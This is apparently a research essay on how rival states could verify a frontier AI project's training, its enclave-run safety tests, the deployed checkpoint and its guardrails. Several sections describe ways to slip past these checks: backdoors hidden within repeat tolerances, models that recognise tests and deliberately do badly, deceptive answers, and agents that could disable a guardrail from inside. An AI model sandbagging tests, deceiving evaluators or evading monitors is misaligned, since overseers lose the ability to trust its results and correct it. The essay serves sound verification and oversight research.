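Two honest runs with the same data and seed can end with different weights, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding from left to right gives 1. A chip that adds the last two numbers first gets −65,503, which the format can't represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0. The paper also reports that the same short multiplication returned 0 on an NVIDIA L40S chip and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100.

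Different chips divide a large calculation among different numbers of cores, which changes the order of additions, and delays in fetching data from memory can change it further. On a single type of chip, a developer can usually suppress these effects with the right settings. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), for example, pairs of repeat runs from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint had to match in every bit of the weights and the optimiser state before any measurements began. Matching the original run is harder in a verifier's room, which may have another type of chip. With 1,000 chips instead of 100,000, it would also split each batch of data differently and add up the pieces in different groups.

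The traditional solution is to accept a repeat that comes close. Let *W*₀ be the starting checkpoint, *W* the recorded next checkpoint and *Ŵ* the result of the repeat. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between *Ŵ* and *W* by the average distance that the two runs moved from *W*₀:

*e* = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W* − *W*₀‖)

The segment passes if *e* is below a tolerance *ε*. To set *ε*, the two sides can repeat a few undisputed segments on the hardware in question and measure how much the results differ.

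A strict tolerance leads to false accusations. If an honest segment fails once in a thousand times, a sample of 300 will contain at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, which is a high rate for accusations against a nuclear power. The verifier could repeat any failed segment several times before reporting it. A generous tolerance avoids false accusations but leaves room for cheating. Choi and colleagues admit that their method can't detect attacks that change the weights only slightly, and a slight change can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

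Small changes could also accumulate. Each repeat starts from the project's own checkpoint, so an error that passed in one segment isn't counted in the next. If each segment moves the weights by one unit and the tolerance is 1% of that, random errors of this size over 100,000 segments would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 3 units. If the project pushed the weights in the same direction every time, the errors could in theory add up to 1,000 units. Later training would probably undo part of this, and a careful verifier could look for errors that all point the same way. Still, repeating more segments won't catch a change that stays within the tolerance in every one of them.

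*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes the same point in its title, although it covers chains of AI programs, not training. Its procedure fixes the measure of distance and the tolerance at the time of commitment. Rival states would need the same rule, or they would end up negotiating the tolerance after a failed test.

### Exact reproduction

If honest repeats matched exactly, there would be no tolerance to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved exact matches for small models on three types of NVIDIA chip. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer. Two chips usually round to the same number, but sometimes their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. So when a result is close to a boundary,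 the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image model with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of chips. Their unoptimised prototype took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long to train and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long to audit. The log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. Because the weights match exactly, the two sides can also compare 32-byte hashes instead of checkpoints, and search the hashes to find the step where their results first differed.

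A dishonest trainer could choose among the possible roundings, but with only a few dozen doubtful cases per step it couldn't steer the model far. Srivastava and colleagues think it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, though they leave a full analysis to later work. The method's main weakness for a frontier project is that it slows training. Developers train large models with few digits because it is faster, and this method requires more.

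Badash and colleagues imitate the chip without changing the original training. They worked out how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units round and in what order they add by feeding them numbers chosen to reveal the order. The Ampere generation, for example, adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the newer Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once. Using these rules, they reproduced 100,000 random multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. A verifier that knows which chip the developer used would no longer need to own one, which could matter when export controls or secrecy prevent foreign verifiers from obtaining it.

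So far this works for matrix multiplication on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model or extended it to other operations, other manufacturers' chips or training spread over many machines. Repeating a calculation on an ordinary processor is also slow. They consider this tolerable because an auditor has to do it only once, but 0.3% of a frontier run is still an enormous calculation. Srivastava and colleagues also left distributed training for later, so the exact methods do not yet handle the feature that makes a frontier run hardest to repeat.

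### Proofs that need no repeat

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. This would be close to ideal for verifying training, because the project could show with a short mathematical proof, and without a secure room, that the committed data and code produced the committed weights.

The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to produce. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed 22 minutes for a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes. Srivastava and colleagues could train and audit a comparable step in 6 seconds. If the proving time grew in proportion to parameter count, a model with a trillion parameters would need about four years for one step on the same small batch.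 This is a crude extrapolation, but the gap is so large that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

Other systems are faster. *zkDL* (2023) reported less than a second per step for an eight-layer network of 10 million parameters and a batch of 64. The networks and the proofs differ, so comparing the two times doesn't show whether the field has progressed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reviewed the field and found few publications on proofs of training. Most of the early ones dealt with much simpler models. Some schemes reduce the work by proving only randomly chosen steps, so the sampling arithmetic and its blind spots apply again. A frontier project could perhaps use such proofs for small facts about its records. Shavit, for instance, suggests proving the distance between two checkpoints without revealing either.

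### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts serve as training data, so most of the data don't exist when the run begins. Shavit saw no obvious way to commit to such data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply, because the seed that protects against forged histories depends on knowing the dataset. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is the stage that OpenAI's guidelines cover.

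Part of the method may still work for reinforcement learning, where each step generates attempts, scores them and adjusts the weights. If the project keeps the attempts and scores, a verifier can repeat the adjustment as in ordinary training. The verifier can check that the attempts are genuine by having the recorded checkpoint generate a sample of them again, which amounts to repeating inference. The project can commit at the start to the grader, the program that scores the attempts.

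Regenerating an attempt requires more precision than repeating an adjustment. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of the text. *EigenAI* (2026), a developer's paper about inference, describes how to avoid this by making every run identical, so that a verifier can check an output by comparing two strings. Operators have to fix the exact version of the drivers and switch off every feature that might change the order of calculation. When the model uses tools, the verifier also needs the recorded responses, because a website may return something different the next day. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* treats a tool's response as part of what the developer commits to. But tool responses are also an easy way to bring a virus protocol into training,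 so the verifier would have to search them for excluded material.

The project could also cheat by choosing which attempts to report. It might generate a thousand, keep the hundred that push the model where it wants, and report only those. Each reported attempt would pass when repeated. Baker and colleagues mention a possible remedy in which the outputs depend on a number that the verifier supplies. If that number fixed the seed of every attempt in sequence, a missing attempt would leave a visible gap.

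Choi and colleagues also describe a version of their method that uses a new seed for each large batch of data as it arrives. This might suit reinforcement learning that alternates between collecting attempts and training on them, although they don't claim so. Many systems do both at once, so their records also have to show which version of the model generated each attempt.

Reinforcement learning also makes the rule of always repeating the final stage harder to follow. Repeating that stage takes little compute if it accounts for 0.02% of the total. If it accounts for 20%, the verifier can repeat only the last part in full and has to sample the rest, so it can again easily miss a brief departure in the middle.

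### What a pass tells the verifier

Under Shavit's plan, the project first gives the verifier only hashes. It then supplies the real code, data and weights inside the secure room, and only a result of "passed" or "failed" comes out.

If 1% or more of the run contained departures large enough to fail a repeat, there would be at most a 5% chance that all 300 random segments passed. A passing result also means that the fixed checks at the beginning and end of the run succeeded. The verifier doesn't learn what the data were, how large the model is or what it can do. It also doesn't learn whether the excluded datasets are absent from the declared data, unless another program in the room searches for them and reports a second pass or fail.

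A failure is harder to interpret because it could come from cheating, a missing file, a faulty chip or a tolerance that was too strict, and a one-word result doesn't show which. In Shavit's plan, a failure leads to an investigation, which needs more information than the room was supposed to release. The search that Srivastava and colleagues use to find the disputed step could limit how much the project has to reveal, since it might have to explain only that step. But the search works cleanly only if honest repeats match exactly.

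Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if the verifier chooses the questions. A few hundred tests that each report whether the data contain a particular document could reveal a lot about the data. The project will therefore want to read every test before it runs. That conflicts with Shavit's idea of keeping some tests secret, and the two governments would have to decide which tests the project may see and how many answers may leave the room.

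## Running the declared safety tests on hardware both sides can check

The hypothetical project's second claim is that it ran the declared tests on the named checkpoint and got the stated results. A rival could check this by repeating the tests in a secure room, but the project's weights and the rival's test questions would both be in that room, and both governments would have to trust the people who run it. Running the tests in an enclave (a sealed part of a processor, also called a trusted execution environment) shifts part of that trust from people to a chip.

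The test questions need protection as well as the model's weights, because a project that saw the questions in advance could train its model to give harmless answers. Questions also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models it examined.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

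The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an operator loads a testing program, the chip hashes the lowest layer of software before starting it. Each layer then hashes the next one before handing over control, up through the operating system to the testing program. Engineers call these hashes measurements. If the operator changes one line in any layer, that layer's measurement changes. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at every start and destroys at every stop.

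An outside party that wants proof sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the measurements, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The outside party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its random number to make sure the report is fresh, and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If everything matches, the outside party encrypts its data with the enclave's public key, and only the software it has just checked can read the data.

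A measurement is of little use unless someone knows which software produces it. If developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, so two rival states can each calculate the expected measurement. The source code for the chip's own lowest-level software usually isn't published, so the states have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

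Large models run on GPUs, which need their own attestation. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for recent NVIDIA chips. The GPU signs a report, and the verifier uses one NVIDIA service to check that the chip's certificates are still valid and another to look up the expected measurements. A verifier in Beijing would therefore rely on an American company's servers.

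An enclave keeps outsiders from looking in, but it doesn't stop the software inside from sending data out. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out that a user has to check what the software does as well as confirm that it is running. Schambach and colleagues found that in ordinary cloud systems, an administrator may be able to open a session inside the enclave and read the data there. The two governments would have to examine the whole software stack for such weaknesses before either put secret data into the enclave.

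### What a signed test result covers

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working system for testing a model in this way. It assumes that the developer will not show its weights to the auditor and that the auditor will not show its test to the developer. A test runs as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts and publishes an attestation with its new public key.
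3. The developer checks the attestation and sends its encrypted weights. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a software sandbox, so that neither side's material can interfere with the measurements.
5. The test produces a single overall result. The chip signs it together with the hashes, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

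In simplified form, the statement is

*A* = Sign(*P*, *H*(*M*), *H*(*C*), *H*(*D*), *R*)

where *P* stands for the measurements of the enclave's software, *M* for the weights, *C* for the test code, *D* for the questions and *R* for the result. Anyone can check the signature without seeing *M*, *C* or *D*.

For claim 2, the rival also has to know that *M* is the named checkpoint. The rival already holds a commitment to that checkpoint, and the enclave can check the weights it has just tested against that commitment. A match shows that the project did not submit a weaker model under the same name.

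The statement covers one run of one test and doesn't show how many other runs the project discarded. This is a realistic worry, since Trask and colleagues cite a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. The problem mostly goes away if the questions belong to the rival. Every new enclave generates a new key, so the rival has to send its questions again for each run and can count the runs. If the project wrote the test itself, the rival can't count the runs this way.

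Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter to fit into memory. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions (MMLU), text summarisation, and toxic conversations (ToxicChat).

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
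|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's own prices, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Most of the extra cost over a GPU comes from running without one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

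The gap in exam scores matters more for a safety case than the cost. The compressed copy scored lower than the model run on the GPU at 16 bits per parameter. If compression also makes a model worse at dangerous tasks, testing the compressed copy will make the full model look safer than it is. The system can prove that the copy came from the full model, but the score measures only the copy. Claim 2 is about a particular checkpoint, so the enclave needs to fit the full checkpoint.

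### Trials with real secrets

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial with a GPU enclave. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data whose owners don't want to share it, worked with staff from Anthropic and AISI. They ran GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing anything secret.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and no model had ever processed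 them. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set of prompts on harmful content.

Each side had to approve the other's code before anything ran. Since the code can also contain trade secrets, the method described by Trask and colleagues lets a party black out parts of it. A program then confirms that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

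The trial fell short of this. Replacing Google's proprietary components with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code remained uninspected, which AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report through its own service. AVERI could accept this reliance on Google because Google was a cooperative partner, but a rival state could not.

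AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and judged them, which a state might also refuse to allow. In a test of the hypothetical project, the rival would read a frontier model's answers to questions about biological weapons. A grading program inside the enclave could avoid this by releasing only the score. The signature would then cover the grading too.

Every model tested in these trials fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the enclave would have to span at least 13 GPUs. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step.

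The slowdown seems tolerable. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5%, but on the newer H200, Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. Even a 63% overhead would only make a test take longer, and in the trials most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

Governments and companies have their own reasons to develop the technology further. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between OpenMined and the American government's centre for testing AI, and cites national security as one reason a model or test may have to stay secret. Microsoft offers a service that runs models in enclaves to protect customers' prompts, and OpenAI is working on something similar. Anthropic wants to use enclaves to protect its weights as well.

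Many tests of dangerous abilities now give the model tools and a long task, so a single score leaves out most of what happened. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) run such an agent inside an enclave on an Intel processor and an H100. A monitor blocks any action that isn't on a permitted list and enters every action and decision in a signed record. Several regulators can check the same record without trusting one another, which would suit an international body whose members are rivals. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

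An agent that contacts outside services can leak the test questions, and claim 5 already forbids internet access during tests. But even an offline test has to release a result. Before any user data leave the enclave, Shiina and colleagues' system records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a tamper-evident log, which made tasks take 0.44% longer. With a log like this, the project could confirm that only the score had gone to the rival.

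### When the state under test owns the chips

All of this depends on the signing key. Trask and colleagues describe the protection as sound unless the computer's operator and the chip's maker collude against the user. A company that rents machines from a cloud provider can reasonably assume they won't. That assumption is less safe for a national developer, which runs its own machines and whose government may be able to give orders to the chip's maker.

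Suppose an American project tests its model on Intel and NVIDIA chips, and China is the verifier. The project and both manufacturers are under the US government, which could produce a valid signature for an invented score if it obtained a manufacturer's keys. If a Chinese project used the same chips and the United States were the verifier, China would worry that the US government could use the manufacturers to obtain the model's weights.

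Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on enclaves from different makers, so that each party can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. An American and a Chinese chip could both sign the score. They acknowledge that one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights and the questions. Each state would have to put its secrets into a chip from the other side, and I expect few governments would agree to that for a frontier model.

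The chip also has to withstand attacks by the people who physically hold it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that physical access to a server was enough to compromise current enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes the products of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel as the ones whole industries rely on. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks were outside the scope of its enclave technology. Intel (2025) also maintained its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope.

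Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a cloud business, whose customers mostly fear hackers and curious administrators. But a national developer owns the building and can take as long as it likes to attack the hardware. According to Intel, related research exposed attestation keys, among other assets. A state that extracted such a key could sign any score for any checkpoint. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical access from their threat model. Schnabl and colleagues, writing a few months before the October findings, relied on memory encryption to keep out even an attacker who had the machine.

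Manufacturers do repair some weaknesses. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for another flaw that takes physical access to exploit, although the company considers it outside its threat model. For a different flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum firmware version a verifier should look for in an attestation, so a rival can refuse reports from chips without the repair. This check helps only with publicly known flaws, and a capable state may know of others.

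*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware for treaties should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip will resist a state forever. Safety tests are a good place to try this because they need few chips. The two governments could buy a server on the open market, seal it, watch it with cameras from each government and use it only for the tests. Doing the same for all of the project's 100,000 chips would be far harder, at least until someone builds secure hardware for the purpose. A jointly guarded server is close to the secure room that the enclave was supposed to replace, but the guards and technicians would never see the weights or the test questions.

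### When a faithful test proves too little

Scher and Thiergart divide the problem of testing a rival's model into three parts: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets, and having a test that works. Enclaves address the first two. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that assurance fails on the third. A model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so outside testing cannot establish that the property is absent.

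Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. An enclave can fix the first problem but not the second. They accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure bias, but not as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. In its inability argument, the hypothetical project also argues for an absence, since it infers from low scores that the model can't do certain dangerous things.

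Claim 2 is that the project ran certain tests and got certain results. If the model recognised the tests and held back, the tests may have been inadequate, but the claim is arguably still true.

That reply works for an honest project with a narrowly worded claim. It fails if the project taught the model to do badly on anything that looks like a test. The weights, score and signature would be genuine and claim 2 would be literally true, but any rival would call it cheating. The evidence would be in the training data, and re-running can miss a small addition to that data. Secret questions are only a partial defence, because a model can learn to recognise the style of a test without having seen its questions.

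It also fails when the safety case covers the quality of the test, as with OpenAI's thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested. If the hypothetical project declared, as one of its results, that its model recognised fewer than 5% of the tests, an enclave could prove that the declared detector ran and reported 3%. But to know whether the 3% was accurate, the rival would have to judge the detector, which means judging adequacy.

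A model that behaves differently under test also weakens claim 3. The rival can confirm that the tested and deployed checkpoints have the same hash, but identical weights can still behave differently in the two settings. The enclave might make this worse if its restrictions make a test easier for the model to recognise.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. In work they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators usually lack the access for this, but an enclave could run a probe without showing anyone the weights. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to suffice on their own. False alarms are one reason for caution. In a test with 10,000 answers, an honest model would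 set off about 100 false alarms. A model that deceived on 20 answers would set off about 119 alarms, which an honest model could occasionally reach by chance.

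## Checking that the tested model and its safeguards are what is in use

A signed test result covers one checkpoint on the day of the test. In claims 3 and 4, the hypothetical project states that every day afterwards it uses only that checkpoint, only for internal research, and that every output passes the declared safeguards.

Commercial experience suggests that a rival shouldn't assume the model in use is the one that was tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the reference weights. Smaller or compressed models cost less to run, which gives any provider a motive to substitute one. A state project short of chips has the same motive, and it might also want to use a stronger model than the one it declared.

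The verifier can examine the outputs of the model in use. Hashing the weights file isn't enough, because the chips may have loaded a different file.

### Repeating a recorded request

The project could log every request with its output and settings, and hand over a hash of the log each evening. The verifier would then pick entries at random and run the declared weights on the same requests on a machine in a secure room. The two texts will often differ even if the project used the declared weights. A language model scores every token it might write next, and the program that runs it usually chooses among the highest-scoring ones with some randomness. Even without that randomness, the texts can differ because of rounding, which depends partly on how many other requests the chips are handling at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model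 always took the highest-scoring token, but produced 80 different texts when it answered the same prompt 1,000 times.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the verifier run the request and the recorded output through the model together, instead of generating a new text. At each position, the verifier checks what the model would have written next given the recorded text so far, so an early difference can't cause later ones. The model can also process all the positions in parallel, often with three to five times the throughput of ordinary generation.

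To deal with the randomness, both sides use the same seed. For each possible token *i*, the program computes

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is a random number derived from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. The program writes the token with the highest *z*. The verifier recomputes these values and measures how far the recorded token falls short:

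*δ* = (highest *z*) − (*z* of the recorded token)

Suppose the highest value is 5.4. If the recorded token also has 5.4, *δ* is zero. If it has 5.3, rounding could explain the difference, but if it has 2.1, something else is probably wrong. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

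Without a shared seed, a verifier can only check whether the model would plausibly have written the text. Karvonen and colleagues easily defeated that check by compressing a model and adjusting its temperature until its outputs looked as plausible on average as the original's. Detection fell almost to chance, though the test with a shared seed still worked.

### What the experiments detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used different chips and different ways of dividing the work among them. The altered runs each changed one setting. The table shows roughly how many tokens are needed for near-perfect detection when at most 1% of honest batches set off an alarm.

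| Change | Tokens needed, from text alone | Tokens needed, from internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Working memory of the conversation compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Not covered |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for the largest model on mixed hardware | Not covered |

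The last column describes a second method, in which the project also saves a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. Activations reveal a change even where the text stays the same. But this method doesn't check how the program chose the tokens, so a project could write any text and then compute a valid fingerprint for it.

A few thousand tokens is a small sample for a project that produces billions, but false alarms need more care. A verifier that tested one batch a day with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly accuse an honest project three or four times a year unless it retested before reporting a failure. The two states would also have to agree on which software an honest project may use. With the largest model, one ordinary program for running it differed from another about as much as the compressed memory did, and Karvonen and colleagues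 left that program out of their main comparison.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that comes closer to testing for a swapped model. Once every 32 tokens, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and counts how many differ in their exponent, roughly their order of magnitude. At most 28 of the 128 differed in honest repeats on various chips and software, compared with at least 125 when the model was different and at least 67 when the prompt had been secretly altered. A cut-off of 38 separated all the cases. The prompt result is useful for claim 4 because some safeguards are standing instructions to the model, and this check could expose a project that had removed them.

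*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a use of the method outside a laboratory, in a reinforcement learning run where untrusted computers generated the model's attempts. Auditors checked a random selection of these attempts up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced them.

Neither set of experiments covers the substitution that matters most for claim 3, in which the project secretly keeps training for, say, three weeks and uses the newer checkpoint. Its weights would differ only slightly from the declared ones. Ong and colleagues warn that slight further training is much harder to detect than a different model, and the main experiments in *DiFR* changed only precision and sampling. Averages can also hide a violation of the word "only" in claim 3, because the average for a large batch would hardly change if one request in a hundred went to another model.

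### Exact matches and hidden requests

An exact match would leave less room for such changes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness between runs comes from unrecorded conditions. Repeated runs agreed in every bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. The project would mostly have to log fixed facts about its setup, plus the batch size at each step.

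Logging the batch size can also help the verifier detect undeclared requests. Suppose the project declares 15 requests in a batch but adds a sixteenth from an undeclared user. The rounding in the 15 declared outputs may then match a batch of 16, which would reveal the extra request. This doesn't always work. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The check would also miss hidden requests run in separate batches, because they wouldn't affect the declared outputs.

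Developers are making their systems more predictable for their own reasons. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted deterministic inference. Some of this newer software gives the same result at every batch size, which makes runs easier to repeat but removes the trace a hidden request would otherwise leave. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require the developer to use software that preserves that trace.

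Badash and colleagues imitated a chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Cankaya did this for larger parts of a model, reproducing the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip, and found no differences in 71 million values from one part of a small Qwen model. Checking 3,200 random requests would give a 96% chance of catching a project that misreported 0.1% of its requests. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that this check would take about 30 server processors a day. A sample ten times larger with very long texts would take nearly 3,000 processors a day. The emulator has not yet run a model of frontier size.

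Even a perfect match shows only that the declared model would have written the recorded text, not that anybody received it. The project could give its researchers answers from a secret checkpoint, run the same requests through the declared checkpoint later, and log only the second set of answers, and every entry would pass. To rule this out, the verifier needs the outputs to be recorded as they leave the machines, before the project can replace them.

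The verifier also needs the declared weights each time it repeats a run. *IMMACULATE* (2026) puts the reference run inside an enclave so that the auditor doesn't have to hold the weights. Between rival states, this again raises the question of who controls the enclave's keys.

### Proof that a safeguard ran

A classifier is itself a model, so a verifier can use the same methods to repeat a sample of the classifier's decisions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that produces evidence at the moment of use. A guardrail here is a program that inspects what an AI agent reads, writes or does and blocks whatever breaks its rules.

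The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. An enclave measures the wrapper when it starts. Only then does the developer load the agent, which stays private and which the enclave does not measure. For a request *x* and a response *r*, the enclave signs

*σ* = Sign(*m*, *H*(*x*, *r*))

where *m* is the measurement of the wrapper. If the measurement and the hash are both correct, this response came out of that wrapper, and the wrapper contains that guardrail.

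Jin and colleagues tried the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed statement 100 times and the response 100 times, and the check detected every change. Each task took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, and each signature took another tenth of a second. The machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave needs a lot of memory.

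The setup's content-safety check would not suit a rival state, because the guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, through an outside service, OpenRouter. The signature covered the code that called the classifier but not the classifier itself. Since OpenRouter passes requests on to other providers, the user would again have to trust that the right model had answered. A national project would have to run the classifier inside the enclave as well.

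Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. A guardrail makes mistakes, and because its code is public, a malicious developer can study it and find inputs that get past it. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper and switch the guardrail off from inside. They recommend admitting only agents that consist of instructions and have no code of their own. Users should also insist on guardrails that the research community considers good practice, although two rival governments may not both accept that community's judgement.

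### Whether it ran on every output

A proof of this kind covers only one response, so it can't establish claim 4, which covers all of them. In the demonstration, people chatting with the agent could ask for a proof at any time. But a project could produce a valid proof for every request that a rival asks about while also running a second copy of the model without the wrapper.

Each proof covers only one output, so the rival needs an independent count of outputs to check that every one has a proof. If 10 million outputs left the guarded machines in a month, the project should be able to produce 10 million valid proofs. This works only if the traffic record is complete and no copy of the weights exists outside those machines. Signing all 10 million outputs would take one machine about 11 days, which is little for a project of this size.

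Sampling is a poor substitute here. If 50 of the 10 million outputs skipped the safeguards, a random sample of 3,200 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them, even though those 50 might be the only ones that mattered.

The safety case also has to define "output", because an agent can run code or send a file without showing anyone any text. The wrapper can cover these actions only if they have to pass through it. A drafter who writes "every output" but means only the final answers leaves all of these actions out, perhaps by accident.

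### Whether it works

In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The unsafe outputs it missed would have gone through with valid proofs attached.

Whether 54% is good enough is a question of adequacy, but if the safety case states a rate, the rival can test that claim. Suppose the project declares that its monitor catches 95% of planted attacks. The rival plants 500 of its own, and the monitor catches 400, or 80%. Either the declaration was false or the rival wrote harder attacks than the project had. To avoid that dispute, the safety case would have to specify how testers choose the attacks, but a project that knows the method can prepare for it.

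### Telling research from other uses

The air force could be using the declared checkpoint even with all its safeguards on. The chips, code and weights would be the same as for internal research, and only the requests and the people sending them would differ.

Sometimes even the requests are the same. A researcher might ask the model to find flaws in an internet router's software to measure how good the model is at hacking. An intelligence officer could send the same request, receive the same answer, and then use the flaw. Nothing in the data centre distinguishes these cases, so the verifier has to rely on indirect evidence.

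*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, two of which concern what a model is used for. One is to identify the account behind each request and keep a record, which the large cloud providers that Ansari examined already do. In a state project, however, the government issues the accounts and can give an officer a researcher's login.

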